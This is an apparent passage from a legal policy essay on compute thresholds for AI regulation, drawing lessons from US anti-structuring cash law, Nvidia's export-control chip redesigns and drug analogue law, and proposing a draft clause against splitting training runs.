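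TIGTA examined how Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators had used this power. It took a random sample of 306 from 431 investigations between 2012 and 2014 in which structuring was the main ground for a civil seizure. It could determine the source of the money in 278. In 252 of those, or 91%, it found no evidence that the money came from a crime or was involved in one, apart from the alleged structuring. The investigators established tax violations in 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

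Many of the people in the 91% may still have illegally structured their deposits, and TIGTA itself thought the patterns were compelling in many cases. The figure also covers only one programme of civil seizures. But the IRS said the programme's purpose was to disrupt criminal enterprises, and fewer than one case in five produced evidence of tax violations or any other crime.

According to the audit, agents generally seized the money on the strength of the deposit pattern and interviewed the owner afterwards, usually the same day, before the owner knew about the seizure. In 54 cases the owner gave a realistic explanation or defence, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no sign that anyone had considered it. TIGTA also found 37 cases in which the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute in return for settling the forfeiture. Only one of the 252 owners with lawful money took a case as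 far as a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

According to TIGTA, the Justice Department had encouraged "quick hits", meaning fast seizures and negotiated settlements instead of slower investigations into drugs or money laundering. Money may also have encouraged these seizures, since police forces and other agencies that took part could ask for up to 80% of what the government kept. By September 2015 they had been allotted $25.3 million of the $57.5 million forfeited since 2012.

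Richard Weber, who led the IRS investigators, replied that the programme "never violated the structuring laws", as Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reported. He was largely right about what the law allowed. Section 5324 does not distinguish between a drug dealer and a restaurant owner. When a statute allows seizure based on a pattern of deposits alone, nothing in it directs investigators to the drug dealer, and the restaurant owner is easier to find.

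In October 2014 the IRS stopped seizing money from legal sources for structuring, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with such civil seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015. In 2016 the agency began writing to about 1,800 owners, inviting them to request their money back. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 then limited seizures for structuring to property that came from an illegal source or that the owner structured to hide some other crime. Owners are now entitled to a prompt hearing if they ask for one.

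The 2019 Act did not change the crime itself. The U.S. Code lists no amendment to section 5324 after 2004, so a prosecutor can still seek prison for someone who structured honest earnings. Such prosecutions seem fairly rare now. TRAC's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a page from a group that collects federal enforcement data, showed four convictions for part of the 2026 fiscal year. The true number may be higher, because such counts often record only the main charge in each case.

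There is little evidence on whether the offence deters people. According to the FFIEC, structuring is among the suspected crimes that banks report most often, which shows that banks look for it and that customers still do it after decades of prosecutions.

### What the clause adds to a good counting rule

A bank's customer has no duty to report, so splitting a deposit would break no law if section 5324 didn't exist. An AI developer, however, has its own duty to register a model. Under the counting rule proposed in the last section, three stages of 4 × 10^25 operations add up to 1.2 × 10^26 however the developer divides them among providers. If the developer doesn't register the model, it has broken that duty, and a prosecutor doesn't have to explain why it used three providers.

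An anti-structuring clause would still be useful if cloud providers also had to report large training runs. Each provider in the example knows about only 40% of the threshold, so it reports nothing and is not at fault. The developer has prevented the reports, as Ratzlaf did. The clause would also let prosecutors act before the total crosses the threshold. After two stages the developer has used 8 × 10^25 operations and may have no legal duties yet, but its plans could already show that it is splitting the run to avoid the threshold.

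If a legislature can pass only the counting rule or the anti-structuring clause, it should pass the counting rule. Without that rule, a split developer would escape the duty itself, and every case would depend on proving the developer's motive.

### A draft clause

The draft below assumes that developers must register models trained with more than 10^26 operations and that cloud providers must report any training run they know exceeds that threshold.

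1. A person commits an offence by dividing the training of a model, or by arranging or knowingly assisting the division, if:
   - the model's total training computation is more than 10^26 operations, or would have been if the plan had been completed;
   - the person knows that the law requires a registration or report above a set amount of training computation; and
   - the person's sole or dominant purpose in dividing the training is to prevent that registration or report, or to make it inaccurate.
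2. "Dividing" means placing computation that counts toward one model's total in separate runs, accounts, providers or companies.
3. There is no offence if the developer registers the full total on time, lists every provider and company involved, and does so before any official asks about the training.
4. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, but never more than the maximum for knowingly failing to register.
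5. The government may not seize or keep any model, equipment or money for a breach of this clause unless a court has convicted the owner.

An AI clause should identify the duties it protects by section number, as Section 5324 does for reporting rules. A ban on arrangements to avoid "any requirement of this Act" would also cover a company that delayed a sale to keep its revenue below $500 million, even though the delay would not hide a model.

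The draft deliberately defines dividing more narrowly than cash-reporting law defines structuring. Replacing "transactions in currency" with "training runs" in the cash definition would make it an offence to conduct one or more runs, of any size and in any manner, for the purpose of evading the report. A developer that performs a single run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations because it doesn't want to register would arguably be guilty. The draft avoids this by requiring both a division and a total above the threshold, as the Senate committee's $2,000 example suggests. It also refers to computation that "counts" toward the model, so the act of dividing always matches the counting rule.

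Like section 5324, the draft covers people who help. Ratzlaf's wife and the casino employee who took him around the banks were his co-defendants. In an AI case, the helper might be a cloud salesperson who suggests opening three accounts so that each stays below the reporting threshold. An engineer who only sets up a job that someone else has divided would usually lack the necessary purpose and wouldn't be guilty.

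The "sole or dominant" test makes convictions harder than the South African wording would. That is reasonable for an offence punishable by prison, because training in stages is normal and a manager should not be convicted merely for being glad to avoid some paperwork. The Australian list of factors could still guide juries: the size of each stage compared with the threshold, the gaps between stages, and whether the developer gave all its providers the same name and the same description of the work. The jury should weigh these factors, since a statute that presumed guilt from them would repeat the mistake of treating a pattern as proof.

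Under the draft, the accused must know that a reporting duty exists but needn't know that dividing a run to avoid it is a crime, which has been the rule for cash since 1994. Ginsburg's objection, that the conduct isn't obviously wrong, is stronger for training than for cash, but a notice to customers can answer it. In 1988 the Treasury proposed making banks tell customers about section 5324, then withdrew the proposal the next year. Seferis and Fist believe that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training, so requiring a notice in every large contract would be simple. The notice would tell customers about both the duty and the offence, and a signed copy would help to prove what they knew. A later section considers whether the accused must also have known the total.

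Registration is the only exception in the draft. The draft does not list acceptable reasons for splitting a run, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, because every defendant would claim one, and the purpose test already protects a developer that had such a reason. The exception protects someone who planned to hide a run but changed their mind. It also lets an uneasy developer divide the work however it likes once it has told the authorities the total compute.

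The penalty limit keeps structuring from being punished more harshly than open refusal to comply. Under New York's law, a large developer that openly refuses to file its disclosure statement risks a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. If the state added a five-year structuring offence without changing that penalty, structuring to avoid filing would be a crime, but openly refusing to file would not. A legislature that isn't willing to make knowing failure to register a crime has no good reason to make structuring one. The draft's five-year maximum copies the cash offence, and a legislature could set a higher maximum for developers that split a run to hide a breach of a ban or an emergency order.

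### Five developers

These cases compare the draft with a clause that copies the American cash wording.

| Developer | Copied cash wording | Draft clause |
|---|---|---|
| A: trains a smaller model to stay below the line | Arguably guilty | Not guilty |
| B: splits a run among three providers, and its messages show why | Guilty | Guilty |
| C: splits a run to save money and to avoid a report | Probably guilty | Depends on the main purpose |
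| D: distils a small model from its own registered one | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| E: splits a run without knowing of any duty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Developer A wanted to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, learned about the registration duty and settled for 9.5 × 10^25. It avoided the duty on purpose, and there may be emails to prove it. But it did not split a larger run into smaller ones, and it got only the model that 9.5 × 10^25 operations can produce. Under wording copied from the cash-reporting law, those emails would be strong evidence of purpose, and the developer's lawyers would have to argue that nobody can "evade" a duty that never applied.

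Developer B is the clear case. It needed 1.2 × 10^26 operations and could have bought them all from one provider at the same price. Instead it split the purchase among three. Its head of infrastructure wrote that 4 × 10^25 each "keeps everyone under the reporting line", and the company registered nothing. The total is above the line, the message shows that the writer knew of the duty, and there was no other reason for the split. The case is easy only because of the message. If the same person had made the decision in a phone call, a prosecutor would have the three invoices but could only suspect why the purchase was split.

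Developer C has the same three providers and the same total, but splitting the run saved it $15 million on a job that would otherwise have cost about $120 million. A memo to the board lists the saving and adds that no provider will have to report. The jury can ask whether C would have divided the run if there had been no reports to avoid. It probably would have, since $15 million is a good reason and filing a form costs very little. If the saving had been $50,000 and the memo had dwelt on keeping the regulator away, the answer would be different. Even if C is acquitted on this charge, it still had to register the model, and the prosecutor can charge it with failing to do so if the failure was knowing.

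Under the South African test, C would be guilty in both versions of the story. Some prosecutors would prefer that, because they would not have to argue about which purpose came first. But the test would also allow a felony conviction based on one sentence in a board memo about a decision the company would have made anyway.

Developer D, like the company in the earlier distillation example, trained a student on its own teacher's outputs, but it registered the teacher first. Under the combined test suggested there, the teacher's training counts toward the student's total, which comes to 2.25 × 10^26. Because D did that computation in separate runs, it "divided" the student's training within the meaning of the clause. But it did so to get a cheaper model, and it had already told the authorities about the larger part of the computation. If D forgets to register the student, it breaches only the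 registration duty.

The result changes if D never registers the teacher, trains it through a friendly company that appears independent, and does so to keep the computation out of the student's total. The draft covers this because its definition of dividing includes separate companies, but a clause that mentioned only "runs" might not cover it.

Developer E is a university spin-out that rented chips from three providers because none of them had enough available. Nobody there had heard of the registration duty. It lacks both the knowledge and the purpose, so neither clause applies, although it may owe a civil penalty for failing to register. Its ignorance would be hard to believe if each of its three contracts contained the notice described above. A founder who suspected a duty and told the staff not to look it up should not benefit from ignorance either, and American courts often treat such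 deliberate blindness as knowledge.

### Where the comparison with cash breaks down

Large amounts of cash usually have to pass through a bank to be useful, and banks have long had to report unusual activity as well as large transactions. A customer who structures deposits therefore has to deceive an institution that is watching for structuring. The three state AI laws put their duties on developers and don't require cloud providers to report large training runs. Until a legislature creates a reporting duty for cloud providers, an anti-structuring clause has almost nothing to protect, except in the rare case where prosecutors learn of a plan before the total crosses the threshold.

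Some developers also own their hardware. A company that trains in its own data centre has no outside provider to hide a run from, so splitting the run between two of its own buildings conceals nothing. It would evade the law by not registering. The law has to reach such a company through the registration duty, inspections and employees who report what they know.

Training in stages is also much more ordinary than making repeated deposits of $9,500. Developers save a model and resume from it, move work between sites to find electricity, and carry out post-training separately from the first run. Even with cash, the pattern alone is poor evidence of structuring. FFIEC warns examiners not to assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on a Monday and the same sum on the Wednesday. In an example from AUSTRAC's *Reporting structuring*, a customer whose income comes mostly from social security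 makes four cash transactions totalling A$26,500 over two days, and the bank looks into her income before reporting its suspicion. For a training run, the equivalent of her income would be evidence such as false names or three different descriptions of the same job, since the stages alone are consistent with ordinary training.

Cash can be added up exactly, but computation often has to be estimated. A developer could honestly believe that its three stages came to 9.8 × 10^25 operations when the true figure was 1.02 × 10^26. A clause based on purpose handles this fairly well, because a developer that thought it was below the threshold had no report to prevent, though a defendant could also claim that belief falsely.

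In other respects the offence fits AI better than cash. Punishing the owner of a lawful restaurant for preventing a report on its deposits seems harsh because the government doesn't need the report. A report on a very large model is valuable even if its developer is honest, because the risk comes from the model as well as from the company's intentions, so preventing that report always does some harm.

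The owners in TIGTA's sample gave up because fighting would have cost them too much, but a company that can spend $100 million on a training run can afford lawyers. A repeat of the IRS episode is therefore less likely while runs of this size stay expensive. If they become cheap and the threshold stays the same, smaller organisations will cross it, just as ordinary shops now take in more than $10,000 in cash.

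Forfeiture would do even more damage in AI than it did with cash. The government can return a seized bank account with interest, but a company may not survive a year without its chips or model. The usual reason for seizing first is that cash can disappear quickly. Cloud providers' records of a training run are much harder to get rid of, so investigators have time to ask questions before seizing anything. If the model itself is dangerous, an emergency order can stop its use directly, whether or not the developer structured anything.

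## Dealing with products designed to fall just below the line

Under the draft clause in the last section, a developer that trains a smaller model to stay under a threshold commits no offence. A legislature may still worry that the smaller model is nearly as dangerous as the larger one would have been. American export controls on AI chips show how a government can respond to this kind of problem. They set numerical limits on computing performance, and wilfully exporting a chip above those limits without a licence is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Since 2022 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has repeatedly designed chips for China that fall just under the limits.

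### The limits, and the chips that followed

The first limits appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, required a licence to send a chip to China, which it would normally refuse, if the chip met both of two tests:

- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more; and
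- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Nvidia's A100, the chip in the first section's example, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by 16 gives 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both tests. In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, which calculated just as fast but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. It did the same with the newer H100 in 2023, producing the H800. Neither the A800 nor the H800 needed a licence. The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the faster links, so Nvidia could not, without a licence, sell slowed A100s that customers could switch back to full speed.

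Slower links make it harder to train one model across thousands of chips, but good engineers can work around much of the problem. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. A year after the first rule, the bureau concluded that some chips below the line were "nearly comparable" to restricted ones for training.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped the test of link speed. It kept the 4,800 limit, under the name "total processing performance", and added performance density, which is that figure divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several small ones. For chips meant for data centres, the new limits were:

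| Total processing performance | Performance density | To export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notification |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notification |

An exporter of a product in the notification band had to tell the bureau before the first shipment. Within 25 days the government would either let the sale proceed or require a licence.

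Nvidia needed only weeks to respond. Fortune (2023) reported on 21 November that the company was already working on chips that would not trigger the new limits. The main one was the H20, and the others also sat close to an edge. (The chip figures here come from Nvidia's specifications and press reports.)

| Chip | Limit it stayed under | Its own figure |
|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | Link speed of 600 gigabytes per second | 400 |
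| H20 | Performance of 2,400 | 2,368 |
| L20 | Density of 3.2 | 3.1 |
| L2 | Performance of 1,600 | 1,544 |
| RTX 4090 D, a gaming chip | Performance of 4,800 | 4,707 |
| RTX 6000D | Memory speed of 1,400 gigabytes per second | 1,398 |

The last limit in the table came later. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, but its memory was faster, which matters a great deal when a trained model answers requests. The 2023 rule did not limit memory speed. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. By then Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of the chips that quarter, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). The requirement also covered other chips with comparable memory or link speeds. By August the press was reporting on the RTX 6000D.

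### The position in late 2026

The government has since become more permissive. In August 2025 it licensed some H20 sales, which brought in only about $60 million, according to Nvidia's annual filing of February 2026. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, whose processing performance is nearly seven times the H20's, in return for 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips of that class. In February it granted a licence for small quantities, but Nvidia had earned nothing from that licence by the time of its annual filing. In August 2026 Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China for the quarter to late October.

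Some senators want to take the decision away from the executive. In April, Jim Banks, Elizabeth Warren and four others introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which would cancel existing licences for China, refuse new ones until the administration had sent Congress an AI strategy, and then require 30 days' notice to Congress before each approval. It would ban the most powerful chips outright, along with any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that meets the 2023 limits on performance and density. The ban on newer chips would stop Nvidia from designing another one to fit between the old limits and the new ones.

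The bill repeats an old mistake, though, because its general definition of a covered chip includes memory speed but its test for banning new chips outright does not. A new chip with the H20's figures would need a licence but would escape the ban. The Under Secretary could not adjust the bill's numbers until two years after the strategy arrived, and the bill sets no deadline for the strategy. The bureau could still add chips to its own control list, which the bill also covers. Like the other pending bills, the bill will expire with the present Congress.

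### Redesigning a chip and smuggling one

Nobody prosecuted Nvidia for the A800, the H800 or the H20. It announced the first two publicly and sold all three while no licence was required.

The export rules broadly prohibit evasion. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, nobody may "take any other action with intent to evade the provisions" of the Export Control Reform Act or the regulations. The Act itself, as reproduced by Casemine, uses almost the same words, and a wilful breach carries the 20-year maximum. The better reading is that an engineer who slows a chip's links because of the rule is not evading it, since the rule did not restrict chips with slow links, though the literal wording might seem to cover this. Officials have blurred the distinction. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing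 Semiconductors* (2023), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of shutting off "pathways to evade our restrictions", although the main change was to restrict chips that had been lawful. An AI statute that borrowed the export wording should state that building a product below the line is not evasion.

Prosecutors have charged people who used deception to move restricted chips. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. The Justice Department said they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips and falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison.

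In November 2025 a federal grand jury in Florida indicted four people for conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, among other charges. The indictment alleges that they sent 400 A100 chips to China through other countries, using a front company with a property firm's name. The A100 does the same calculations as the A800, which Nvidia had sold to China openly. The alleged smuggling therefore differs from the A800 sales in what people did rather than in how much computing power reached China, and a jury can understand false paperwork without knowing what performance density is.

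### Three ways to respond to a redesign

The bureau took a year to change the metric, and Nvidia lawfully sold the A800 and H800 in the meantime. The H20 was on sale within a few months of the new rule. But the new rule did reduce calculating speed. The A800 had given up none, while the H20 had to give up about 85% of the H100's. A product designed to fall just below a line isn't a failure of the law if it is much weaker, but it may be weaker only in the respect that the law measures. The H20 was not weaker in memory.

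The notification band came in the same rule, so it was just as late, but decisions inside it took 25 days instead of a year. Nvidia's next chips fell below the band. The H20 missed it by 1.3%, and the RTX 4090 D stayed under the 4,800 threshold at which even gaming chips needed a notification. Companies can still design products to fall just below a band, but its lower edge is further from the products the government worries about most, and it puts little burden on an exporter that is willing to notify.

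For AI training, an early notice would serve the same purpose as the low registration line suggested earlier. If it were due from 5 × 10^25 operations, a developer planning a run just under 10^26 would have to halve its computation to avoid filing, and few would do that. The notice should not by itself trigger a prohibition, because a developer that expected a refusal would have a strong reason to stop at 4.9 × 10^25.

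A directed licence letter tells one company that a named product now needs a licence. It takes effect on arrival, but officials have to decide to send it. In December 2023 US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip around the line to enable AI, she would control it "the very next day". Nvidia's H20 still sold without a licence until a letter restricted it in April 2025. Letters also did not stop companies from redesigning chips. The government first restricted the A100 by letter in August 2022, and Nvidia announced a modified version, the A800, about ten weeks later. Nvidia responded to the 2025 letter with the RTX 6000D within a few months.

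Letters have a great advantage for criminal law because the recipient knows exactly which product is covered. But they depend on the government of the day, which licensed some H20 sales four months after restricting them. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders resemble these letters. If Congress dropped the orders' compute threshold, as suggested earlier, they could cover a training run that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

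### How drug law treats near-copies

Drug law takes a more ambitious approach. Chemists used to get around drug bans by slightly changing a banned molecule, since the new substance was not on the list. In 1986, in the same package of laws that made structuring a crime, Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. It treats an unlisted substance intended for human consumption as a banned one if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in either of the two strictest categories. Most courts also require that its effect on the nervous system be substantially similar or greater, or that the seller claim or intend such an effect.

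The Supreme Court decided what the accused must know in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had supplied a shop in Virginia with "bath salts", stimulant powders that he compared to cocaine and methamphetamine but labelled as not for human consumption. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him if he intended people to consume a substance that was in fact an analogue. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, and that a prosecutor can prove the necessary knowledge in either of two ways:

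- the accused knew that the law controlled the substance, even without knowing what it was; or
- the accused knew the features that made it an analogue, even without knowing that the law controlled it.

McFadden argued that the Act was too vague unless the accused had to know that the substance was an analogue. The Court answered that the Act, as the Court interpreted it, was not vague, and that a knowledge requirement reduces such concerns in any case. Lower courts have generally upheld the Act too. But in *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado found it too vague as applied to one stimulant, partly because scientists could not agree whether its structure was substantially similar to that of a banned drug. Computer scientists will disagree much more about whether two AI models are substantially similar, because models can't be drawn on paper and compared the way molecules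 can.

### What an analogue clause for AI would have to compare

A banned drug has a fixed chemical structure and fairly well-known effects, but an AI model has nothing that corresponds closely to that structure. Models with the same architecture can differ greatly in ability, and models with different architectures can perform alike. Training computation is no better as a measure of similarity, because a rule covering models trained with an amount "substantially similar" to 10^26 operations would only set a lower, unpublished threshold.

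That leaves effects. A clause based on what models can do would have to settle:

- which model is the reference, and whether it stays the reference once ordinary models overtake it;
- which tests to use, and how close the scores must be;
- whether the tests allow tools, further fine-tuning or long computation on each answer; and
- who runs the tests, since an outsider may have no access to an unreleased model.

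California's vetoed SB 1047 shows how hard it is to write a rule for models that fall below a compute threshold but perform like those above it. Early drafts covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by commonly used benchmarks. The drafts didn't specify which model to compare against, which benchmarks to use or how close the results had to be, and legislators removed the test before the bill reached the governor. Better definitions of dangerous capability might help, but they belong in a capability threshold rather than in a clause about similarity to other models.

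McFadden's second kind of knowledge would also, unfortunately, make a developer that tested its model carefully easier to convict than one that released the same model without testing it. A developer would know the features that made its model an analogue only if it had run the tests.

Regulators have already tried a milder approach with chips. The 2022 rule covered products listed elsewhere that "meet or exceed" the numerical limits, and exporters complained that they could not tell how to classify their goods. A year later the bureau replaced those words with a list of nine categories. The AI OVERWATCH Act would return to less specific wording by covering chips "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to listed ones. Because it would amend the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation of that provision could mean 20 years in prison. Unlike drug sellers, exporters can ask the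 bureau to classify a product before they ship it.

Officials should decide in advance whether two AI models are substantially similar, rather than leaving the question to a jury after the event. Courts might uphold a clause that left it to a jury if the clause required enough knowledge on the defendant's part, but the people bound by it would still have to guess whether it covered them. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and the provider's extra duties follow from that decision. A criminal statute could punish only breaches of those duties committed after the developer received the decision. Caputo warns that the European scheme may rely on a few leading companies whose models the authorities already watch, and could struggle if many more developers reach the frontier. A criminal statute that relied on designation would face the same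 risk.

Drug law has a more precise method that could be adapted to copies of a known model. The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 bans a class of substances by listing the chemical changes that turn fentanyl into a member of the class, so nobody has to judge overall similarity. The AI equivalent would list ways of deriving one model from another, such as fine-tuning, merging or training on a substantial share of the original model's outputs. A developer can check its own records for these steps. The FRONTIER Act's provisions on derived models already take this approach, but they apply only while an emergency order is in force.

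## Keeping the number current as algorithms improve

Nvidia had to redesign its chips to get under the export limits. An AI developer can end up under a compute threshold without trying, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less training compute. If a legislature writes 10^26 operations into a criminal statute and never changes it, the offence will gradually stop covering models with the capabilities that worried the legislature. It will also start to cover many other models, because companies spend more on training every year.

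### What happens to a fixed number

Suppose a dangerous capability needs C operations today, and training methods improve by a factor of g each year. After t years the same capability needs

C / g^t

operations. The table applies this to a capability that needs 10^26 operations at the start.

| Improvement per year (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Cost of renting chips for the third-year run |
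|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $8.7 million |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $1.1 million |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 | $57,000 |

The last column uses the median rental price of an Nvidia H100 in August 2026, $3.38 an hour, and assumes that each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, about what Meta achieved when training Llama 3. At that price and speed, the original run would cost about $235 million.

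The computation needed for the capability falls below the European threshold of 10^25 after a little over two years at the slowest of these rates, and after ten months at the fastest. The American figure of 10^26 dates from October 2023, so any capability that actually needed that much computation then would now be somewhere in the fourth column.

### Where the three rates come from

The rate of 3 comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. It covers only pre-training from 2012 to 2023, so it misses the post-training methods behind much of the recent progress.

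The newer estimate, a factor of 6 a year, comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which placed 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe. Within a family, capability rose by an average of 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Across the leading models of all companies, capability rose by 0.297 points a year after allowing for extra compute, a gain the researchers attribute to better methods. Getting the same gain from compute alone would have taken about 6 times as much compute each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

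This estimate depends heavily on the Llama models. One family implies a 4-fold improvement a year and another 20-fold, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Following the most efficient models at each date, instead of the most capable, gives a central figure of 9 and a range of 3 to 40. The estimate also excludes distilled models, which makes sense for studying algorithms but leaves out one of the main ways to reach a given capability with less compute.

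The rate of 16 comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast later developers can match an earlier result with less compute. For each score on a widely used index of benchmarks, it finds the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them and fits a line through them. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average gives the 60 in the title.

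The individual slopes differ widely, with one score level implying a 2-fold improvement a year and another nearly 30,000-fold. A reader of the full post objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which later developers could easily beat. Rerunning the analysis without them lowered the average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16, and the reader withdrew that objection. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, and some newer models do more of their computation when answering. MIRI forecasts a 20-fold improvement over the next year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 200.

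Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates of algorithmic progress in pre-training and finds error bars from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its best guess, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It suggests that much of the gain comes from better training data, and that some may come from methods that help large runs more than small ones. In one experiment, a newer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an old one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds at the scale of modern models, a single value of g is wrong even as an average, because the rate at 10^26 operations differs from the rate at 10^23.

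The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a legal threshold, because a statute about dangerous models should account for how soon someone can build one with less compute, whether through a better algorithm, better data or copying. It is also the most uncertain rate. But the 80% intervals from MIRI and Epoch AI both have a lower bound of 2, meaning that the compute needed halves each year. Even at that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 operations now will need only 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A drafter can't say how fast the threshold will become outdated, but can be fairly sure that it will lose most of its reach within one legislative term.

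### The opposite error

Training compute has grown even as algorithms have become more efficient. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. Erben and colleagues estimate that it grows four- to fivefold a year. If the largest run today used 10^27 operations and compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest run in three years would use 6.4 × 10^28. The developer of a model trained with 10^26 operations would then have used less than 1/600 of the leader's compute but would still have the same duties.

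Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations by June 2025. The count is partly guesswork because developers often don't publish their training compute. To find undeclared models, Epoch AI looks for benchmark scores that match those of weaker models known to be above 10^25. This method becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient, because smaller runs can reach the same scores.

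Forecasts agree that the number of models above a given compute threshold will grow, but they differ widely on how many there will be. Projections by Erben and colleagues for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP, made for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. For 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI expected about ten models by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

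Training compute doesn't always rise from one leading model to the next, though. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, because it had focused on post-training a smaller model. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4.5 by roughly a year of frontier progress. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, but a statute that covered only runs that set a new compute record would have missed GPT-5.

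Erben and colleagues argued that a compute threshold would be damaged most if companies kept reusing a base model and improving it with post-training that uses little compute. Capability would rise while the compute count hardly changed, and lowering the threshold would cover many weak models without reliably catching the strong ones. They saw no sign of this when they wrote, a few months before GPT-5 came out.

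Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. One meant to pick out the leading models has to rise roughly as fast as training budgets, while one meant to mark a fixed level of danger has to fall roughly as fast as methods improve. With budgets growing fourfold and efficiency sixfold each year, the ratio between the two correct thresholds grows by a factor of 24 annually. A single number written into law for both purposes will therefore be wrong for at least one of them within months.

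### Is a stale filter still useful?

Hooker used this drift to argue against compute thresholds in the form governments have adopted. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, a much larger model released seven months earlier, in September 2023. The usual approximation, six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, gives about 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama. A threshold of 10^24 would have covered only the weaker model. She recommended thresholds that move with the distribution of models, combined with other measures of risk.

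The lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn make similar points in *Beyond FLOPs*. They list newer architectures that need less computation, including Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as ordinary models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. They also worry that developers will stop training at the threshold and release models with more errors than necessary. But they want bright-line rules and think a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty. Hooker's composite measure of risk would have to avoid becoming such a test.

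Heim and Koessler answer that the threshold should only be a first filter. This deals well with half of the criticism, because little is lost if Falcon's developer files a form and the authorities find nothing alarming.

The defence is weaker for models under the threshold, because the filter gives nobody a reason to examine them. This problem is somewhat reduced because the developers with the most compute usually reach a new capability first, when it is still expensive, so the authorities can learn about it from a run above the threshold. By the time a smaller company can reproduce it for $1 million, the danger is at least known. Erben and colleagues argue on similar grounds that regulators should use other tools to handle the spread of old capabilities, and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

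These arguments support using a compute threshold as an early-warning filter, which can still be useful when it is out of date, but a threshold used for a ban has to stay current. If it is a crime to build a model above 10^26 operations because such models are too dangerous to exist, the same model built three years later with 5 × 10^23 operations is equally dangerous but legal.

### Who may move the line

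The FRONTIER Act gives the job of updating the threshold to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary must set the threshold at the level "best calculated" to include models that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't. The Under Secretary must also take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. However, the bill only allows the threshold to increase. If tests showed that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could help someone make a nerve agent, the Under Secretary would have to consider that fact but could not lower the threshold to cover the model.

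The reviews are also slow. The Under Secretary must conduct one at least every two years, and if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, it falls 36-fold in that time. An increase in the threshold takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and applies only to duties that arise later.

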